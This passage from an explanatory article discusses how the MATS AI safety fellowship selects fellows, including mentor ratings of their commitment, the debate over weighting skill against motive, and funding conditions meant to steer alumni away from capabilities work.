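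Some of these barriers are lower now. A former fellow had to take a safety course before attending the fourth round but not before the eighth, in summer 2025. MATS has raised its stipend again, and Anthropic pays its safety fellows far more, so low pay no longer puts off many people who are mainly interested in their careers.

MATS also asks mentors to rate how strongly fellows care about reducing risk from AI. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow scored 8 out of 10, and 85% scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant a fellow was partly motivated by safety but might give it up if it became too inconvenient.

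A critic objected that many of these mentors worked at labs or closely with them, and so had made the choice that worried the critic. MATS replied that lab mentors gave lower scores, averaging 7.3 compared with 8.0 from the others. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. MATS thought lab mentors were stricter, had less committed fellows, or both. The critic thought the scores differed mostly because the fellows did. If so, the fellows with the best contacts at labs also tended to be less committed to safety.

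The former fellow who attended two rounds thought there was some truth in Habryka's claim about half of fellows. A few people in 2025 seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned. The former fellow suggested a short test, taken without internet or AI help, with questions such as why training might give a system a drive for power. More explicit advertising might also put off people who only want MATS on their CV.

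One participant in the discussion pointed out that applicants could prepare for such a test. A track record is harder to fake. MATS asks applicants how long they have been engaged with AI safety, and its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares such answers with the streams' choices. But a stream's choice is weak evidence of what job an applicant will want in five years.

### Skill or motive

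Some people in the field think programs should give more weight to skill. One participant in the 2025 discussion argued that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field is mainly short of people who can run difficult experiments. Someone could build good tools for alignment research without believing that AI threatens humanity.

MATS has noticed the same preference among its mentors, who increasingly choose fellows for their ability to carry out research over their knowledge of AI safety strategy. It sees this as a strength, and says many respected mentors think fellows can learn strategy on the job. It also thinks mentors may value strategic knowledge more as AI agents take over routine experiments.

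Critics replied that someone who doesn't care about the danger will take the best-paid job, which won't be building tools for alignment research. Training programs for beginners can't control what alumni do after they leave, so choosing people with the right motives, and strengthening those motives, may be the best way to influence them. One MATS mentor instead looked for people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works. But someone driven by curiosity alone could satisfy that curiosity just as well by building more powerful systems.

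The person who had defended selecting for skill later conceded that mentors probably think mainly about finishing the current project, and that MATS could give more weight to applicants' long-term plans. MATS rejects the great majority of its applicants, so it could probably select for motive without losing much skill.

Skill seems to matter more than motive for the research a fellow does in 12 weeks, but less for the jobs they take afterwards. MATS could test this with its existing mentor ratings, by checking whether fellows rated 5 for motivation in winter 2023–24 are more likely to work on capabilities now than those rated 9.

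### Conditions on funding and other jobs

Funders can also attach conditions to their money. The Future of Life Institute, for example, requires doctoral fellows who join certain labs to give away half their pay. The rule doesn't require anyone to judge a fellow's motives. But it applies to safety teams too, so it makes sense only to a funder that already thinks safety work at those labs is harmful.

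A milder rule might cover only capabilities jobs, though someone would have to decide which jobs count. Short fellowships also have less to offer in return. Few people would agree to give up half a lab salary for a 12-week stipend, and the strongest applicants, who have other options, would probably be the first to refuse.

Programs can instead encourage alumni to work outside the AI labs. A commenter who worked in AI policy asked whether training people for the labs was the best thing MATS could do, since labs already attract and pay for top technical staff far more easily than governments can. MATS replied that it was in touch with alumni at the UK's AI Security Institute and wanted to help its American counterpart hire.

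*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggests that most alumni in safety already work for non-profits. The main obstacle to sending more there is a shortage of entry-level jobs. Fellows could start their own organisations, but MATS said in 2024 that many alumni who tried had struggled to raise money. Its founding track now gives some of them a mentor and a stipend while they try.
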